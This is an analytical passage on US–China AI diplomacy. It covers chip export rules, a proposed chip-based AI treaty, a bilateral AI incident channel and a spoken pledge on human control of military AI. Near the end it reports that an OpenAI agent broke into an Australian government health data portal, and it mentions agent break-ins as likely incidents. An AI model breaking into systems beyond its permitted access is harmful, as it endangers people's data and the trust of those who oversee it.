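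American export rules reach far into other countries' economies. A Malaysian data centre has to find out who owns its customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers to treat a refusal to answer as knowledge of a forbidden use. In the five newly restricted countries, companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips without a licence if they report monthly, while their local competitors need one. That exemption supports Aaronson's concern about discrimination, though American officials could reply that American companies are easier for them to supervise.

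The rule also shows how an AI treaty might work. A government already traces chips through intermediaries to foreign data centres and asks who is training which models. If the same system enforced an agreed limit, members could promise one another a steady supply of chips and cut off any member that broke the rules. Chips would suit this better than knowledge because developers need new ones every few years, while knowledge can't be taken back once shared. Access to models over the internet, which Stafford and Trager mention as a possibility, would be even easier to withdraw and would give a lagging country less help in building its own.

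Access to American chips may be becoming a weaker incentive for China to accept limits on AI. The United States lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few orders, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought China was building its own chips and was probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, China still has reason to want better American chips, but each year of investment in its own industry makes it less willing to accept limits in return for them.

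### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments already discuss AI alongside trade. They held their first dialogue on it during their regular trade consultations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After President Xi visited Washington that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. Their announcements use different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text about "Super Intelligence" and a Chinese one about "AI".

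The same meeting produced a plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and more talks about American shortages of rare earths. Including these subjects in one package doesn't mean that either government exchanged a concession on one for a concession on another. Neither government promised to limit AI development, so the tariff cuts could have secured little on AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two sides had not clarified which AI incidents would justify using the communication channel or what information they would exchange.

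The channel can't do much until the two governments settle those details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger.

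On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Six days later, the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips. Bessent's Treasury had helped to write the rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

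President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance. The secret letter in the chip agreement contained a number, whereas here the two governments still have to decide which decisions count and how much human involvement is enough.

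The wider truce is also short, running until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An AI promise tied to this truce could collapse over a dispute about soybeans or rare earths. This is the main risk of issue linkage, and the aircraft truce shared it.

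Stafford and Trager's model helps explain why the talks have produced so little. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model, a laggard in that position refuses to give up the race. President Trump has also made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, so the leading country is refusing too. McGuire still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks. That could matter in the model too, because a government that expects worse accidents has more reason to accept a bargain.

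### Rules made by two for everyone

If the United States and China did agree on limits, other countries would benefit without signing anything, because the training runs that the limits prevented could not endanger them. In this respect, an AI agreement between two producers would be better for outsiders than the 1986 chip agreement, which raised the prices they paid for chips.

The objection is that the two countries would also decide which risks mattered. They might prevent the loss of control over a superintelligence, which threatens both of them, but ignore fraud or abusive imagery in languages that few of their voters speak. They could also agree to bar everyone else from training large models and present the ban as a safety measure. Many countries made a similar complaint about the first draft of the nuclear treaty. Schwab and colleagues write that a government without frontier developers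 has to govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax".

Other governments do not all want the same thing, and some may welcome any limit that the two leading countries accept. Waiting for every government to agree could result in no limit at all. An agreement between the two could start with AI training and leave other subjects to a wider group, as long as it did not stop that group from adopting stricter rules.

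It could also give outsiders information. The American and Chinese incident channel connects only two governments, but AI incidents have already affected others. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. The September arrangement might require the United States to tell China about a similar break-in at a Chinese hospital, but it would not require either government to warn Australia.
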